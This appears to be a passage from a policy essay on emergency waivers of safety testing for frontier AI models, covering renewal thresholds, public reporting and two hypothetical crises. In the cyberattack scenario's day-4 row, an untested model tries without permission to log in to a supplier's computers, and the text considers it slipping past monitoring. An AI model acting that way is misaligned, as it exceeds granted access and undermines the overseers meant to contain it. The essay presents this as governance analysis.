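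The body that approves waivers has to exist before the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments need to know well in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. In a pilot study, they took 13 of the 65 government capabilities they had listed and rated them against hypothetical AI crises. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared it beforehand. They present the results as an illustration because the sample was small and they assigned the ratings themselves. For waivers, preparation would mean having technical staff on call who have already examined the leading models.

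Some emergencies leave no time for a full review. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes a Senate bill that normally requires 15 days' notice to Congress before high-risk military AI is used, but allows notice up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order for up to 45 days and bars a second one unless the facts are materially different. The same ban on repeats would suit waivers. Forty-five days is reasonable for pausing an AI system but far too long for provisionally using an untested one, so the model clause allows 72 hours.

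Whoever approves exemptions may not be independent enough to refuse one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that the FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary running its system no fixed term and no funding. It also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. An internal memo dissolved the board in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telecoms companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has survived for about sixty years because Congress created it by law.

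A statute protects the body better than its members. The same commentary reports that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so an American president could probably dismiss a regulator who refused a waiver. A legislature could instead give the decision on waivers to a judge, as the EU does for live facial recognition. But the judge would need expert advice within hours, and some of the few people able to give it might work for the developer.

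### Finishing the postponed test

Budget reformers want Congress to repay emergency spending so that it doesn't overuse the exemption. The Cato Institute's *Proposals to Reform the Emergency Spending Process* describes one bill that would require Congress to offset such spending over six years. For AI, the equivalent of repayment is finishing the postponed safety test.

The model clause gives a developer 60 days to complete a six-week test, which leaves 18 days to spare. The developer must finish the test even if the crisis ends sooner. Most developers will want to anyway, because they can't sell the AI model to the public until it passes.

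If the deadline passes before the test is finished, engineers may already depend on the model, and switching it off could itself be dangerous. The Energy Department has made a similar argument for keeping an old coal plant open. The regulator could require applicants to keep a tested system ready and to practise switching back to it during the first weeks.

### Rising majorities for renewal

Short time limits seldom end a waiver when the official who granted it can also renew it. Several recent proposals have this weakness, including Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let the defence secretary waive certain prohibitions on military AI for up to a year, then renew the waiver for up to another year. The secretary would have to certify that circumstances are extraordinary and that the system departs from a commander's intent no more often than trained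 human operators do. The second condition is demanding, but the secretary decides both times whether it has been met. The bill's future is uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee based its own language on autonomous weapons largely on a different bill.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would allow much longer waivers. Any company could apply for a two-year waiver of specific federal rules, extendable to ten years, according to Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*. The bill isn't an emergency measure, but a ten-year waiver would outlast almost any emergency.

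Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. His 2004 plan for an "emergency constitution" mainly concerns the detention of suspects after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was in session, or for up to two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. After that, the government would need the support of 60 per cent of the legislature for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent from then on.

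Ackerman thought it unrealistic to expect 80 per cent support for a state of emergency indefinitely, unless terrorists kept striking with devastating effect. Requiring only a simple majority for each renewal is a much weaker limit. He noted that Israel's parliament could renew a state of emergency every year by simple majority, and that the country had been in one since its creation.

The scheme also lets legislators who have voted for the emergency twice oppose it the third time without seeming weak. A government that knows it will soon need the opposition's votes also has a reason to use its powers mildly.

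Ackerman's plan also guards against a government letting an emergency lapse for a day and then declaring a new one so that it again needs only a simple majority. After a lapse, the threshold falls as slowly as it rose. If renewal required 80 per cent when the emergency lapsed, a new declaration would need 70 per cent after two months, 60 per cent after four and a simple majority only after six.

The model clause gives the regulator the first 60 days, because a legislature could hardly vote on every brief waiver. For the US Congress, with every member voting, the thresholds would be:

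| Renewal from | Majority | Senators | Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 61 | Simple | 51 | 218 |
| Day 121 | 60 per cent | 60 | 261 |
| Day 181 | 70 per cent | 70 | 305 |
| Day 241, then every 60 days | 80 per cent | 80 | 348 |

The drawback is that a small minority gains a great deal of power. From day 241 onward, 21 senators could end a waiver that the other 79 believed was saving lives, or demand unrelated favours for their votes. This is easier to accept for AI waivers than for Ackerman's emergencies, because when a waiver lapses, people usually have to return to an older model rather than go without.

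### A public count

No one can tell whether waivers are becoming routine without counting them. The waiver rules for US civilian agencies are a good starting point. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency must report a waiver within 30 days and include the justification in its public summary. If the agency keeps a use of AI secret, it must still publish how many such uses have a waiver and how many safety practices it waived for each. The model clause would add the type of duty waived and the length of each waiver to these reporting requirements.

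The FRONTIER Act allows the commerce secretary to black out secret parts of a published order but requires a description of what is missing and a reason for the omission. Ackerman would go further. He would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees, and the committees would see every document immediately and decide how much to make public. An opposition party has reason to expose abuse but also to protect real secrets, because voters might blame it for helping the enemy.

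Federal review of new AI models is currently much less open. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had still not published the review framework in October 2026. It wasn't clear which models the framework covered, so outsiders could not have counted the exceptions.

Publishing waivers could help an attacker by revealing that defenders depend on an untested model. Even a count of waivers would hint at this if it rose from zero to one in the week of an attack. The regulator could update the count monthly, which would hide when most waivers were granted but still show how many there are.

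### Closing other routes

Agencies can also avoid a duty without a waiver. The deadline for applying safety practices to "high-impact" federal uses of AI came in April 2026, and almost no agency was using a waiver. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

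These reclassifications may have been correct, since an office assistant is not obviously dangerous. But a count of waivers would not have included them, so the regulator should count and explain reclassifications too.

A rule can also exclude whole categories from the start. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the new federal review. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which would probably exempt much military use from the Act's emergency orders.

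The same bill has a useful limit on general emergency powers. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict an AI model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8, unless another law expressly referred to that section. A developer could challenge an unauthorised order in court. The model clause applies this rule to waivers, so a governor could not suspend an AI test under a general disaster law.

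If the law allows only one route to a waiver, that route can fail when officials need it. The Canary Institute observes in its commentary that the FRONTIER Act doesn't explain how the Commerce Department should work with the agencies that defend against or investigate a cyberattack. If an attack disabled the AI regulator's systems, nobody could grant a waiver, so the law should name a deputy in another agency.

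### A ten-day cyberattack

Suppose attackers shut down part of the power grid while a promising new model is one week into its six-week test.

| Day | Events | How the clause applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two million people lose power. Engineers search for the flaw with the best tested model. | No waiver, because the tested model may be good enough. |
| 2 | The tested model has found nothing after 24 hours. At noon the energy department asks to let 40 engineers use the new model. | At 6 p.m. the duty officer allows 72 hours of use, on an isolated copy of the grid's control software. |
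| 3 | The new model finds the flaw. | The waiver enters the count. The regulator holds back the details. |
| 4 | The model tries to log in to a supplier's computers without permission. Monitoring software blocks it. | The developer reports the incident within 24 hours. |
| 5 | The 72 hours end at 6 p.m. | The full regulator reviews the incident and allows further use with tighter isolation. |
| 6 | A water company that has not been attacked asks to use the model to check its systems. | The regulator refuses, because the test is not blocking an urgent action. |
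| 7 | Engineers write a patch and try it on spare equipment. | Use continues for this task only. |
| 8 | Engineers install the patch at the first substations. | The same limits apply. |
| 9 | The developer asks to release the model to all its customers. | The regulator refuses, because no waiver allows public release. |
| 10 | Power returns everywhere. | The need has ended, so the waiver ends, more than seven weeks early. |

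The developer would finish the test around day 37. The clause works in this case partly because the attack has a visible end. The votes are never needed, and the test deadline hardly matters. Nearly all the protection comes from the floor and the limits on scope.

The weakest point is the decision on day 2. The duty officer has six hours, which is too short to rule out rare dangerous behaviour, and two million people have no power, so the officer will almost certainly approve the exemption. If the model had got past the monitoring on day 4, the later steps would only have recorded the damage. The attackers might also be using the same model, which the officer could not have known.

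Preparing before a crisis would help more than writing a better exemption clause. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review in which developers could give national security agencies early access to advanced models, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A 30-day review that began on the first day of this attack would end nearly three weeks too late. But if the agencies had already had access to the new model, the duty officer could have asked them how it behaved.

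### A three-year war

Suppose a war lasts three years and the safety law covers the armed forces. Air defence planners want each new version of a model as soon as it appears. The developer releases a version about every two months, and testing each one takes six weeks.

- **Day 1:** The military command applies, and the regulator approves version 1 for named planners.
- **Day 45:** Version 1 passes its test and no longer needs a waiver. The planners ask for version 2, which counts towards the same 60 days because the task is the same.
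- **Day 60:** Congress renews the waiver by a simple majority, with few votes against.
- **Day 120:** The renewal needs 60 per cent and passes easily.
- **Day 180:** It needs 70 per cent. Opposition members have now seen the incident reports and ask why the military has not hired more testers. The renewal passes with 73 senators.
- **Day 240:** It needs 80 per cent. Seventy-six senators vote in favour, so the waiver ends.

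The planners then return to the newest version that has passed its test. They have to wait six weeks after each release before they can use the new version. Some lives might depend on that delay if the enemy adapts quickly, which is the military's best argument against the clause. But the refusal still leaves the planners with a working model.

The shared time limit forces these votes. If every version started a new 60 days, the regulator could approve one after another for the whole war without asking Congress, much as EPA has done with summer petrol. With the shared limit, covering the full three years would take 18 renewals, 15 of them at 80 per cent. Under Slotkin's bill, one waiver and two renewals by the defence secretary could cover the same period. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 would require even less. The secretary could waive a restriction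 on autonomous weapons after deciding that an imminent threat made it necessary, and would then have to notify Congress within five days.

After losing the vote on day 240, the military might describe version 6 as a minor update to a tested model, or classify its use as research. The regulator could reject either claim, but it might not learn of it, because the armed forces control most of the information. The president might also argue that Congress can't limit how a commander-in-chief fights a war. A court could take many months to decide, and the planners might use the model in the meantime.

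The most serious threat is an amendment. Suppose that on day 300 the yearly defence bill exempts all "systems that support wartime operations". The bill needs a simple majority in the House and normally 60 votes in the Senate. The waiver had 76 supporters in the Senate on day 240, so the amendment would probably have enough votes. The 80 per cent threshold therefore lasts only while enough of the waiver's supporters would rather lose a renewal vote than abolish the limit. The new exemption would also outlive the war, just as the separate account for war spending continued after the costs that justified it were no longer a surprise.

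Putting the thresholds in a constitution would make them harder to remove, but Germany still found the two-thirds majority it needed to loosen its constitutional debt limit. The rule that other laws must name the clause to override it gives some protection, because Congress would have to state openly that it was setting aside the AI testing law and could not do so through a vague sentence deep in a defence bill.

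Congress could amend the law to improve it, for example by creating a two-week test for small updates to a model that has already passed and funding more testers. Planners would then rarely need a waiver. The worrying kind of amendment removes the test without replacing it. Drafters can limit the damage by putting the floor and the public count in separate sections of the law, so that repealing the limits on waivers doesn't also end incident reports unless the legislature votes for that too.
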